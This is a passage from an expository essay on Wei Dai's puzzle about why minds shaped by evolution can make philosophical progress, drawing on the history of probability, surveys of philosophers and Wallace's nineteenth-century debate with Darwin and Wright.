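# Why human philosophical progress is surprising if evolution shaped our minds

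## The puzzle and the ideas behind it

Humans can make progress on abstract philosophical questions, and it is not obvious why. Natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more offspring than others do, shaped the human brain over a long period in which people foraged, hunted, raised children and dealt with their neighbours. None of these activities seems to have required a theory of probability or an account of what makes an argument valid, yet people with much the same brains later produced both. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, asked in the nineteenth century how it could have produced the mathematical and artistic faculties.

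The puzzle in its present form comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has also worked on cryptography, decision theory and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how people do it). In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai (2010) wrote that human philosophy is "more effective than it has any right to be". The phrase alludes to the older puzzle of the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in physics, and Dai hoped that wondering about philosophy might be similarly fruitful.

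### Dai's argument

Dai's evidence of progress comes from the study of probability and decision-making. People once had no concept of probability. They later began to analyse gambles and expected value, which is what a bet pays on average, and then developed the idea that a probability can measure one person's degree of belief. Bayesian updating gave them a rule for revising such beliefs in response to evidence. Later work added the expected utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, and the universal prior, which assigns starting probabilities to all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to shorter programs. Most recently, Dai and some others came to think that even this combination of ideas is probably wrong or incomplete.

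Given that evolution shaped human minds, Dai would have expected philosophical progress to be "closer to zero". The full argument is as follows.

1. Human beings have made a non-negligible amount of philosophical progress.
2. Progress of that kind takes an ability; people did not get there by guessing.
3. The ability did nothing for the survival or reproduction of foraging and farming ancestors, so natural selection did not favour it.
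4. A trait that selection did not favour should be absent, or present only in a weak form.

From 3 and 4 it follows that humans should have little or no philosophical ability, which is hard to square with 1 and 2.

Dai asserts that there has been progress, but he makes the point about ancestors by asking what advantage philosophical skill could have given a forager or a farmer. The argument also depends on two premises he does not state, that progress takes an ability and that traits selection did not favour should be weak. The "should" in the last premise means "probably". Evolution sometimes produces a strong trait that selection never favoured, so the argument cannot show that human philosophy is impossible, but it does show that someone who understood evolution and had never met a human being would have thought it unlikely.

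How badly that bet would have gone depends on how good people are at philosophy. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, lists being bad at philosophy among humanity's main flaws, but rests his hope for the future on humans having "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" anyway. Both claims can be true if the human ability is weak but real. A weak ability would also make the puzzle smaller, since it is one of the outcomes that the argument predicts. We would still need to explain any achievement beyond what we would expect from a trait that evolution did not favour, but nobody has a good way to determine how much that is.

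Dai asked because he wanted to know how to build an artificial intelligence whose goals would be safe for people. He thought this would require humans either to solve most of the outstanding problems of philosophy within decades or to understand how philosophy is done well enough to program a machine to do it. He was not optimistic, but programming a machine looked slightly easier. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) explained his fear that a powerful AI acting on mistaken philosophical ideas would probably cause waste on an astronomical scale.

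Dai was also motivated by curiosity. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he retraced how an early interest in science had led him to the philosophy of science at about fifteen, probability theory at twenty and decision theory at twenty-five. At thirty-five he was asking where decision theory itself comes from. It seemed to come from philosophers trying to do philosophy, but he could not say what doing philosophy involves. How humans got the ability may be a clue. If it came along with some other skill, researchers could look for the mechanism by studying that skill. If nearly every intelligent mind has it, a machine might acquire it without anyone understanding how. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's 2026 podcast interview with Dai, begins with the still-open question of whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they trust AIs with questions about the long-run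 future.

### Selection without foresight

Dai called evolution "lazy and shortsighted", a metaphor for a mechanical process. A gene variant becomes more common when its present carriers leave more offspring, regardless of what it might do for their distant descendants.

Suppose that half the people in some early population carried a variant that let them see faint stars, but that carriers had one per cent fewer offspring, perhaps because the variant made their eyes slightly worse by day. In the simplest model of selection, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers falls by one per cent each generation. After 1,000 generations, or roughly 25,000 years, the ratio is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, which is about 1 to 23,000. If someone then invents the telescope and sharp night vision becomes useful, the benefit comes too late to preserve the variant, because hardly anyone still carries it.

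A reader parodied *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* by rewriting the essay with astronomy in place of philosophy. The parodist asked why humans can see the stars so well, when evolution could not have selected for a future need to study the sky in order to leave the planet. One mock answer was that stargazing came as a side effect of selection for seeing predators. Another reader took the joke seriously and replied that ancient people steered by the stars, so selection could have favoured star vision directly. The parodist doubted that anyone had steered by the stars before farming began.

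The parody is a good objection to the premise that traits should be weak if selection didn't favour them. An eye that can pick out a predator in very poor light can also pick out a star, because both tasks need sensitivity to faint light. Selection for one ability therefore produces the other without foresight. But the parody also shows that a satisfying answer has to identify what the useful task and the useless one have in common. This is much less clear for tracking an antelope and finding a fault in the theory of probability.

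Biologists have names for these different histories. An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is one. A *by-product* is a trait that exists because it comes with an adaptation, not because selection favoured it. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, but the colour itself didn't help our ancestors survive or reproduce. An *exaptation* is a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, and later gained a new one. Feathers are the standard example. They appeared on dinosaurs that could not fly, probably for warmth or display, and were only later used for flight. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term "exaptation" in 1982.

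By-products and exaptations overlap, since a by-product that becomes useful is an exaptation. Selection can then refine it, as it did the shape of flight feathers, but this takes time. Written philosophy goes back some 2,500 years, or about a hundred generations. Even if a talent for philosophy had led to one per cent more children in each generation, the ratio of people with the talent to people without it would have grown by a factor of only 2.7. So humans must have had nearly all of their inherited ability for philosophy before written philosophy began.

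Traits can also spread without selection. *Genetic drift* is random change in how common gene variants are, which happens because each generation inherits a finite sample of the previous generation's genes. In a population of N people, each with two copies of a gene, a new variant that doesn't affect survival or reproduction has a probability of 1/(2N) of eventually spreading to everyone. For 10,000 people, that is one in 20,000. Mutations are so numerous that some do spread this way, but a complex ability that depends on many genes working together would require a whole series of such chance events. Drift might therefore have added to an ability that selection had mostly built, but it is unlikely to have built a power of reasoning from nothing.

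### What counts as philosophy

Whether philosophical ability was useless to foragers depends on what it is. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when they try to answer confusing questions for which they have no other established method. This covers much more than the work of philosophy departments, including questions about one's own methods of reasoning and early work on questions that now belong to physics or economics.

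On this account, philosophy is very slow but very general. Dai sees no reason to think any kind of problem is beyond it in principle, but a person can spend a lifetime on one question without gaining much confidence in the answer. It therefore makes sense to use philosophy to find faster methods. Dai thinks people did this historically when they used philosophy to work out how science should proceed, then left individual scientific problems to science. A proof settles a dispute in mathematics, but in philosophy there may be no number of rounds of argument that is certain to be enough. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can change its output at any time. If the computer can solve the problem, it will eventually write the right answer and stop editing, but an onlooker never knows whether that has happened yet.

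He also offers a rough model of how a philosopher thinks. The philosopher proposes ideas and arguments and evaluates existing ones, and the experience changes the philosopher in ways that affect later proposals and evaluations. Dai thinks evaluation might be the easiest part for a machine to learn, because there are too few examples of proposals to learn from and nobody can observe the inner changes.

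An account this broad makes the ability look more mysterious, because no single task on the savannah called for a method of answering any question whatever. But a general tool may be worth having for its many small uses, and one reader of the essay suggested such a use for the feeling of confusion. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads a thousand times in a row and is nearly certain about the next toss. If it then lands tails, she should be a little less sure how biased the coin is. (If she began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the standard deviation of her estimate goes up by about 40 per cent.) On this view, confusion is what that loss of certainty feels like, and it prompts her to explore before she bets again. An animal that reacted to surprises this way would do better than one that did not. This explains why we notice that a question is confusing, but not how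 we ever answer it.

Another reader denied that philosophy supplies answers. He argued that philosophers are good at asking questions and at dividing a large question into pieces small enough for some other discipline to work on, but terrible at everything else. If he is right, there is less to explain, though dividing a question well is still a skill with no obvious use in foraging.

### Mind space and the three explanations

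Dai's candidate explanations refer to *mind space*, the set of all possible minds. The idea goes back to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who wrote about the structure of this space in 1984. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in it the biological minds on Earth, any extraterrestrial ones, minds that could have evolved but never did, and all the artificial intelligences that people might build. Humans occupy very little of this space. A human stranger almost certainly feels anger and sadness, can see and hear, and speaks a language. But according to the entry on mind space at the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, these traits result from adaptation to the ancestral environment, and there is no reason to expect them in a random alien or AI. Likewise, even if every human society could produce a philosopher, that would be little evidence that other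 kinds of minds would.

Dai offered three explanations and said he did not know how to tell which was right. The first is that almost all intelligent minds can do philosophy, with rare exceptions such as an expected utility maximiser that cannot question its own universal prior. The second is that philosophical ability came as a side effect of something else that selection favoured. The third is that the ability is rare among minds and evolution was unlikely to produce it, but humans got it through what Dai called "dumb luck".

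Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many, so whether something is true of "almost all" minds depends on how one weights them. Weighting minds by the length of their programs could give a very different answer from weighting them by how likely they are to evolve. One of Dai's readers thought this a reason not to spend much time on the near-universal explanation, which would probably be true for some ideas of mind space and false for others. For the human case, though, the relevant weighting is fairly clearly the one that counts the minds natural selection is likely to produce.

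The explanations are also compatible. The near-universal one is about how common philosophical ability is among minds, while the side-effect one is about how humans came to have it. If intelligence nearly always brings philosophical ability with it, then selection for intelligence gave humans that ability as a by-product. Luck could also have played a part, if the practical skill that produced the by-product was itself unlikely to evolve. All three explanations depend on humans having made real philosophical progress, which several of Dai's first readers did not believe. One of them objected that professional philosophers agree about almost none of the achievements on his list.

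## How much progress philosophy has made

Agreement is the test of progress in that objection, but philosophers can also make progress by drawing better distinctions or finding better methods, even if they still disagree about the answers. They can also start new disciplines, as they did when physics and psychology separated from philosophy. Dai's main example, the theory of probability and decision-making, includes some of all three kinds of progress.

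### From dice games to decision theory

People gambled for thousands of years before anyone could say what a gamble was worth. From the late fifteenth century, Italian mathematicians tried to work out how two players who had staked equal sums on a game of several rounds should divide the money fairly if they had to stop early. This is known as the problem of points. In 1494, Luca Pacioli proposed dividing the money in proportion to the rounds each player had won. Niccolò Tartaglia objected in 1556 that this would give all the money to someone who had won the only round so far, even if the game had a long way to go. He suspected that the problem was for judges to settle rather than mathematicians.

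Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal worked out how to divide the stakes fairly when a game stops early. They did so in letters they exchanged in 1654, which appear in English as *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*. In Pascal's example, each player puts in 32 coins, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They stop when one player leads by two rounds to one. Pascal asks what would happen if they played one more round. If the leader won, he would take all 64 coins. If he lost, the score would be tied and each player should take back his 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32 coins. Each player is equally likely to win the round that decides the other 32, so they should split those evenly. The leader gets 32 + 16 = 48 coins and his opponent gets 16.

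Pascal could then work backwards to earlier scores. If the leader is ahead by two rounds to none, he gets 64 coins if he wins the next round, and if he loses he is in the position just valued at 48. His share is 48 plus half the difference, which is 56. If he is ahead by one round to none, his position will be worth 56 if he wins the next round and 32 if he loses, so his share is halfway between them, at 44.

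Fermat got the same results by counting. When one player leads by two rounds to one, two more rounds are certain to finish the game, and those rounds have four equally likely outcomes. The leader wins the game in three of the four, so the leader's share is three quarters of the 64 at stake, or 48. Pascal was delighted to find that "the truth is the same at Toulouse and at Paris", where the two men lived.

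The calculation is trivial, and Pacioli could have done it. But he lacked the idea that a fair division depends on the rounds still to be played, not the ones already won, and the idea that an even chance of winning 32 coins is worth 16 coins now. His rule gives the leader 42⅔ coins. We can't use arithmetic to show that 48 is right and 42⅔ is wrong until somebody has decided what the arithmetic should measure.

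The new ideas were also easy to get wrong. Suppose a player has eight throws of a die to get a six, misses the first three, and agrees to give up his fourth throw for a fair share of the stake. Pascal had put that share at 125/1296, or about a tenth. Fermat replied that it should be a sixth. Pascal's figure is correct if the fourth throw is valued before the game begins, when the player may never need it. After three misses, the whole stake is still there to be won, and the fourth throw has a one-in-six chance of winning it. We would now say that Pascal had confused an unconditional probability with a conditional one.

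The Chevalier de Méré, the gambler who brought Pascal these problems, had even more trouble. Four throws of one die give a slightly better than even chance of a six. De Méré reasoned by proportion that 24 throws of two dice should give the same chance of a double six, because 24 is to 36 as 4 is to 6. The chance is actually about 49 per cent, and de Méré concluded that arithmetic contradicted itself. He was intelligent and had a lot of experience with dice, but that experience had not given him the concept.

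Pascal's method values a gamble at its expected value, but people soon found a game for which this gives an implausible answer. The game pays 2 coins if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one coin to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli introduced the idea behind expected utility, which is to value a gamble by how much the money matters to the player. He proposed that this grows more slowly than the sum itself. If it grows with the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth only 4 coins.

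In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti measured degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept, which gave a meaning to the probability of events that can't be repeated the way throws of a die can. They also gave a reason why such beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain will pay 0.60 coins for a ticket worth one coin if it rains, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth one coin if it doesn't. He spends 1.20 coins and gets back one, so he loses 0.20 coins whether or not it rains.

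The last doubts on Dai's list are partly about cases where it's unclear what expected utility tells us to do. The best known of these cases is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. If she is right 99 per cent of the time and you treat your choice as evidence of what she predicted, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has one of $11,000. But the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way taking both gets you a thousand dollars more.

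Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, reported a 2020 survey in which 39 per cent of those who answered the question favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. They also asked about a woman who will wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails (in the usual version, she can't remember having woken before). More than three and a half centuries after Pascal's work on probability, philosophers disagreed about how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads. About 28 per cent said a third, 19 per cent said a half, and more than half gave some other response.

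Dai describes real progress followed by disagreement. Nobody still defends Pacioli's rule, but near the frontier even Dai's readers disagreed about whether anything was wrong, and one insisted that Bayesian updating is always right.

### Whether the example is mathematics

Some readers rejected the example. One complained that Dai had made philosophy look effective by counting mathematics and economics as philosophy, then gone back to discussing how hard philosophy is. The reply was that mathematicians need definitions and concepts before they can prove anything, and that philosophy has often provided them. For example, mathematical logic grew out of the analysis of arguments, and calculus out of ideas about motion and speed. The critic answered that the influence ran the other way, because the success of mathematics first inspired people to attempt philosophy as a rational discipline.

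The problem of points partly supports the reply. The concept had to come before the calculation, but the people who found it were mathematicians trying to solve a gambling problem, so it would be odd to credit philosophy as a profession. This hardly matters for the evolutionary puzzle, because two people still made progress in 1654 without an established method for valuing an unfinished game. Even if we call their ability mathematical, we still have to ask why foragers' descendants had it, which is close to the question Wallace asked.

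The critic is right that the example is unusually favourable. Pascal and Fermat could test their ideas by working out small cases in two different ways and comparing the numbers. When Pascal suspected that Fermat's method of counting would fail with three players, Fermat showed him within a few months that it didn't. Someone with a new idea about free will has no comparable way to test it.

### Disagreement on the big questions

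The philosopher David Chalmers thinks philosophy has obviously made some progress. But in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), he claims that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions, such as how mind and body are related or whether we have free will. He counts convergence as "large" if it matches that in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.

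Chalmers measures convergence on the questions that were big at the start of a period rather than those that are big now. This is fairer to philosophy, since questions stay big partly because philosophers disagree about them. He argues that philosophers have come to agree on the old questions less than scientists have on theirs. Because converging on the truth requires agreement, he concludes that philosophers have also converged less on the truth, provided that agreement in science is at least as likely to be correct as agreement in philosophy.

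Chalmers draws his evidence from a survey that he and David Bourget ran in 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. They put 30 questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking analytic tradition, and about 47 per cent replied. Only one view had more than 80 per cent support. Three more had over 70 per cent, and another three had over 60. On the remaining 23 questions, no answer reached 60 per cent.

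| Question (2009) | Most popular view | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes: 82% | Scepticism: 5% |
| Is there a god? | No: 73% | Yes: 15% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and determinism would not rule it out: 59% | Yes, but determinism would rule it out: 14% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 57% | No: 27% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes: 56% | No: 28% |
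| What makes an act right? | Duties and rules: 26% | Consequences: 24% |

One survey can't show whether philosophers are converging. As Chalmers says, we would need the same survey from 1809 and 1909, and equivalents for physicists and chemists. Lacking those, he compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems for his field. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert chose precisely stated problems and Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had already lasted for centuries. But it's hard to believe that better-chosen lists would close a gap this large.

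Chalmers's explanation for persistent philosophical disagreement is that philosophers can nearly always reject a premise. Denying an axiom in mathematics or a well-replicated measurement in chemistry has serious consequences, but a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually find some premise to give up without much difficulty. The result is a more sophisticated version of the old disagreement. Arguments therefore work best against specific claims. The standard example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you look at a clock that, unknown to you, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief about the time is true and justified, but most people would say that you don't know what time it is.

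Chalmers counts the rejection of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief among the things philosophers have converged on, but his 2020 survey with Bourget casts doubt on this. Of those who answered its question about the right analysis of knowledge, 24 per cent accepted or leaned towards justified true belief. Some of them may have meant that the theory is roughly right, or right with a small repair. Even so, if this is a model case of philosophical consensus, such consensus is weak.

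### What changed after 2009

For their 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers went beyond the leading departments and wrote to 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 of them completed the survey. This time they asked directly whether there is any progress in philosophy. Four per cent said none, 47 per cent said a little and 42 per cent said a lot. "A little" was the most common answer, even though we should expect respondents to be generous because they chose philosophy as a career and volunteered to answer at least fifty questions about it.

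The raw results of the two surveys are not comparable, because the second covered a broader population and used different answer options. To measure change, Bourget and Chalmers looked only at departments like those in the first survey and calculated how much support each view had gained or lost relative to its rivals. In eleven years no view moved by more than eight percentage points. The largest gain, 6.7 points, went to non-classical logic, systems that give up some standard law of reasoning. The view that free will is compatible with determinism, already held by the majority, gained 3.5 points. But several minority views gained too, including the view that one should not divert a runaway trolley to save five people if doing so kills one. If philosophers were converging, we would expect most of the movement to be towards a dominant answer on each question, but it was not.

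Among people who took both surveys, most views shifted by less than two points. Much of the change in departments seems to have come from younger philosophers joining them. Scientists are also slow to give up their theories, and eleven years is a short time for questions this old. More recently, *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still found no convergence on the big questions, despite long-term growth in how much professional philosophers publish. The paper connects this with philosophers' reluctance to defer to one another. Scientists can divide a large problem into small ones and build on each other's results, but a philosopher who does this may seem to have stopped doing philosophy.

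### The questions that left

A common reply to this evidence is that once people find a reliable way to answer a question, they stop calling it philosophical. Physics was once called "natural philosophy", and Adam Smith was a professor of moral philosophy before he wrote *The Wealth of Nations*. Psychology, logic and linguistics also grew at least partly out of philosophy. If people always stop calling problems philosophical once they are solved, the remaining ones will look hopeless however good philosophers are.

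Chalmers accepts some of this but thinks it explains less than it seems to. The new disciplines often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists have learned a great deal about perception and memory without settling how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled what meaning is. It is also unclear how much credit philosophy deserves for physics, since the word "philosophy" used to cover a much wider field. Even if we give philosophy all the credit, we still want to know why some questions turned into sciences while others, which people had worked on for just as long, did not. Chalmers finds it implausible that this was luck.

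These are good reasons not to use the sciences to excuse philosophy's record on free will. But the sciences are still relevant to what human beings can do, because their founders had no established method to follow either.

### An optimist and a pessimist

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Daniel Stoljar argues that the case against progress depends on a careless idea of what the problems are, and that philosophers have solved two of the most famous ones as originally stated. Descartes argued that the mind cannot be physical because we clearly understand matter to be extension in space and can see that thought is something else. Later philosophers and scientists decided that matter is whatever fills space, rather than extension itself, and what that is remains an open question. Descartes's argument therefore fails. Hume argued that we can't rationally infer that all emeralds are green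 from the fact that all observed emeralds have been green. According to Stoljar, he assumed that the premises of a rational inference must logically guarantee its conclusion. Hardly any philosopher now believes this, since premises can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

Stoljar sees the same structure in both cases. Each involves three claims: that there is a certain limit on what can be true or reasonable, that a particular thing would lie outside that limit, and that the thing exists, for which there is good evidence. These claims are inconsistent, and philosophers solved the problem by giving up the limit. Stoljar uses this to answer the complaint that philosophers only show what is false. Any solution has a negative part, because it rejects one of the claims. It also has a positive part, because giving up a limit means recognising possibilities that people had ruled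 out.

Philosophers are still arguing about minds and induction, which is an obvious objection to the claim that philosophy has made progress. Stoljar replies that they share a topic with Descartes and Hume but ask different questions about it, much as cosmologists today ask different questions about the origin of the universe from their predecessors. A critical reply, *Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously*, accuses him of avoiding the historical evidence and argues that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in the seventeenth century.

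Stoljar's standard seems too easy to meet. If we define a problem by all the assumptions of the person who first stated it, we solve it whenever we drop one of them, even if the original puzzle remains. Many philosophers think this happened with Hume's problem of induction. We can allow inferences that make their conclusions only probable and still ask what reason we have to trust them, and it's hard to answer without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Descartes's error about matter is a more convincing example of progress, though physicists did much of the correcting.

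Stoljar's case is stronger when he no longer equates progress with final answers. In *Williamson on Laws and Progress in Philosophy* (2019), he says that both science and philosophy progress by giving us better information about what depends on what. He was commenting on the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks that both fields sometimes progress by building better models. By Stoljar's standard, even a theory that few people fully accept can improve on earlier ones.

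The philosopher Eric Dietrich thinks philosophy has made no progress at all. *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (Dietrich, 2011) imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. In a physics lecture, he learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and he faints from shock. He faints again in cosmology and in biology. But in a metaphysics class he understands the professor and raises his hand to correct some mistakes. Dietrich adds that physicists no longer read Einstein's original papers, because they accept the theories and have clearer versions of them, while philosophers still read Frege and Wittgenstein because nobody has established whether they were right.

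Dietrich acknowledges that philosophers have many concepts that Aristotle lacked, but he doubts that these are advances because they haven't led to true theories that everyone accepts. He also denies philosophers the credit for moral progress. He argues that activists and politicians turned people against slavery, and that philosophers still disagree about why it is wrong.

The outcome of the Aristotle story depends a lot on which classes he visits. In his own day, physics and biology counted as philosophy, and he wrote on both. He more or less founded logic, but he would be nearly as lost in a class on modern logic or decision theory as he was in physics. Dietrich himself mentions logics that Aristotle "couldn't have imagined". The story does show that an intelligent person who had missed 2,300 years could join in some parts of metaphysics and ethics after a short introduction, which would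 not be true of any science.

### What each estimate leaves to explain

If Dietrich is right, humans are about as good at philosophy as evolution would lead us to expect, so Dai's first premise is false and there is no puzzle. But his estimate leaves out everything that became a science or a branch of mathematics, and that includes most of the surprising achievements. If Stoljar is right, the puzzle is at least as large as Dai thought, since people have also solved central problems of metaphysics and the theory of knowledge.

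The evidence fits best with something less tidy. People have done extremely well on some questions that had no established method and have hardly moved on others, and an explanation of philosophical ability has to account for both. If humans have a general talent for hard questions, it is strange that so much work on free will has produced so little agreement. If they are simply bad at whatever their ancestors didn't need, it is strange that they have a theory of probability. Chalmers makes the second point himself when he considers the suggestion that philosophy is slow because we did not evolve to be good at it. There may be something in this, he says, but it would take some work to explain why the same isn't true of abstract mathematics or highly theoretical science. (Colin McGinn's answer is that the structure of human minds suits science and does not suit philosophy.)

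One difference is that people can check some ideas much more easily than others. Pascal and Fermat could compare their sums, and Galileo could roll balls down a slope. Chalmers considers a similar answer, that philosophy is further from the data than science is, but thinks it comes close to restating the problem, because it doesn't explain why nobody has found data that settle the philosophical questions. The difference still matters for the evolutionary puzzle, because where checks exist, people can make progress without being reliable philosophers, as long as they have a good idea now and then and recognise when it has passed a test. That is a more modest ability than the one Dai seemed to be asking about, and a forager might have had some use for it.

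## Whether natural selection could have favoured philosophers

Dai's puzzle depends on the premise that philosophical ability was of no use to foragers. Wallace defended a similar premise in 1870 and drew the much bolder conclusion that natural selection alone could not have produced the human mind.

### Wallace's surplus brain

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, Wallace started from a rule he credited to Darwin: selection makes an organism better than its competitors only as far as survival requires. He concluded that selection could not have produced a human organ that was useless when it first appeared, or far better than its use required. If such an organ later became essential to civilised life, he thought we should infer that a mind had foreseen the need, much as a breeder plans an improvement in a farm animal.

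He thought the brain was such an organ. From two collections of skulls, he took average capacities of 94 cubic inches for Germanic peoples, 91 for Inuit, 82 for Aboriginal Australians and Tasmanians, and 77 for the San of southern Africa, whom he called Bushmen. An orang-utan had 28 and a gorilla 30. He summarised the proportions as 32 for "civilised man", 26 for "savages" and 10 for apes. The few prehistoric skulls then known were also large.

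Wallace then compared the size of these brains with how their owners used them. The best mathematics students at Cambridge often got more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list. He guessed that a good mathematician had more than a thousand times the mathematical ability of someone from a tribe that counted only to three or five, though their brains might differ in size only as six to five. He concluded that a forager's brain could, with education, do work "far beyond what he ever requires it to do". He thought hunting and fishing took no more ingenuity than that of the jaguar, which was said to drip saliva into the water and seize the fish that came to eat it. He argued that selection should have given early people "a brain a little superior to that of an ape", but they had one nearly as good as a philosopher's.

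Wallace thought natural selection could explain justice and kindness, because a tribe whose members helped each other would defeat one in which the strong did as they liked. He could not see how it would produce abilities that have nothing to do with other people, such as the ability to form ideas of infinity and eternity, or the abstract notions of number and form that make geometry possible. Dai's puzzle is very similar, but Dai finds philosophical ability surprising, whereas Wallace thought selection could not have produced the abilities that troubled him. He concluded that "a superior intelligence" had guided human evolution, as farmers had guided that of the Guernsey cow. He admitted that he might be wrong about the guide, but said that the difficulties would remain.

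### What is left without the racial assumptions

Much of Wallace's evidence is racist. He ranked living peoples from lower to higher and used those he ranked lowest as stand-ins for early humans. He wrote that their languages had no words for abstract ideas, that they had no foresight beyond their simplest needs, and that their singing was more or less monotonous howling. These claims are false. Foraging peoples have as long an evolutionary history as everyone else, and a language with few number words reflects what its speakers have needed to count, not what they could learn.

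The skull sizes do not support the ranking either. Wallace did not adjust for body size, although the San are on average much smaller than northern Europeans, and he admitted that some of his averages came from only a few specimens. The largest skull he mentioned came from a Mapuche (he wrote "Araucanian") of South America, not a European.

His argument depends on these assumptions more than it may seem to. The surplus he describes is the difference between what a human brain can do and what a forager's life demands of it. He had a generous view of the brain's abilities and a contemptuously low estimate of the demands of foraging. If foraging takes a lot of thought, the surplus is smaller than he claimed.

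But Wallace's puzzle remains if we restate it with ancestors and descendants in place of races. People everywhere have much the same inherited abilities, and all of them descend from foragers, yet some now work on set theory. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers points out in *The roots of scientific reasoning* that large genetic changes are unlikely to have happened in parallel all over the world since then.

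### The replies of Darwin and Wright

In *Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin expected the cleverest people in even the simplest societies to raise the most children, because they made the best weapons and traps. He also expected tribes with many such people to replace tribes with few. (He shared some of Wallace's assumptions about race, and thought that "civilised" nations were replacing "barbarous" ones mainly through the products of their intellect.) Foragers had invented tools, rafts and ways of making fire, and had learned to cook roots that were otherwise poisonous. Darwin could not understand why Wallace thought a brain slightly better than an ape's would have been enough for these inventions and discoveries.

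Imitation makes it harder for natural selection to favour inventive people. Darwin noted that if one man invented a better snare, everyone else in the tribe would copy it out of self-interest. This is good for the tribe, but the copiers then eat as well as the inventor without having his talent, so his children have little advantage over theirs. Darwin replied that a tribe that grew because of an invention would have more chances of producing another inventor, and that the inventor's relatives, who shared some of his talent, would benefit even if he left no children. Both could work, but they depend on competition between groups or families, which is usually a weaker force than competition between individuals.

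Darwin's account also covers only practical intelligence. It explains why people should be good at making traps, but not why they can think about infinity. He thought it would be interesting to trace each mental faculty separately from animals to humans, but said he had neither the ability nor the knowledge to try.

The American philosopher Chauncey Wright had already suggested how the second might come from the first. In *Limits of Natural Selection*, a review of Wallace's book in the *North American Review*, Wright (1870) asked why everything a forager's brain can do beyond his needs might not be "only incidental to the powers which are directly serviceable". He compared this to suction, which many animals use to live. The same principle works a pump, but we don't conclude that these animals have an ability they do not need, or that something was preparing the way for engineers. One useful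 power brings others with it because of how the world works, not because selection favoured them.

Wright could find examples in Wallace's own book, which says that some birds with little variety of song learn from other species in captivity and become much better singers. *Man and Natural Selection*, an unsigned review from the same period, extends the point to tame animals in general, which people can teach to do things they never do in the wild. The reviewer believed in an intelligent First Cause, but thought that unused capacity in humans was no different in kind from unused capacity in other animals. Elephants can learn to stack timber, for example, but nobody thinks that something prepared them for this work in the wild.

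Wright also proposed that language, which is clearly useful, might take enough brain power to explain the size of the human brain. An animal can learn to think of food when it hears a certain sound. A speaker has to do the reverse, starting with the thought of food, turning her attention back to the word for it, and using that word deliberately. Wright thought this reversal was so hard that even a little skill at it might take more brain power than great skill at anything else. Abstract reasoning would then be one more step in the same direction. On his account, the philosopher has the same basic faculties as the forager but uses them more persistently and inherits more from his society.

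If Wright is right, language may account for the large difference between human and ape brains, and there may be no surplus brain power to explain. But he admitted that nobody knew how to measure the brain power that even the simplest language requires. He also put his main proposal as a question, asking whether the philosopher's powers might result from useful faculties. That possibility is enough to show that Wallace's conclusion does not follow, but it does not explain how people got from naming things to wondering what a name is. Steven Pinker later gave Wallace a similar but much fuller answer.

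The two men disagreed about conscience in a similar way. Wallace told a story about Santal prisoners in India who were out on parole, working for wages. When cholera drove them away, two hundred of them walked thirty miles back to prison with their money rather than break their word. He asked how mere usefulness could make anyone value truth so highly. Wright replied that people learn rules through reward and punishment, and that the feelings attached to the rules eventually work like instincts, without any thought of what the rules are for. A bee's sting is useful to the hive even though the bee dies from using it. So a habit of mind can exist because it is generally useful, even if it goes well beyond what is useful on a given occasion.

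Darwin and Wright disputed different parts of the argument that Dai would later make. Darwin thought the relevant abilities were useful to foragers. Wright could accept that abstract thought was useless to them, because he thought a useless ability could still be strong.

### How much thought a hunt requires

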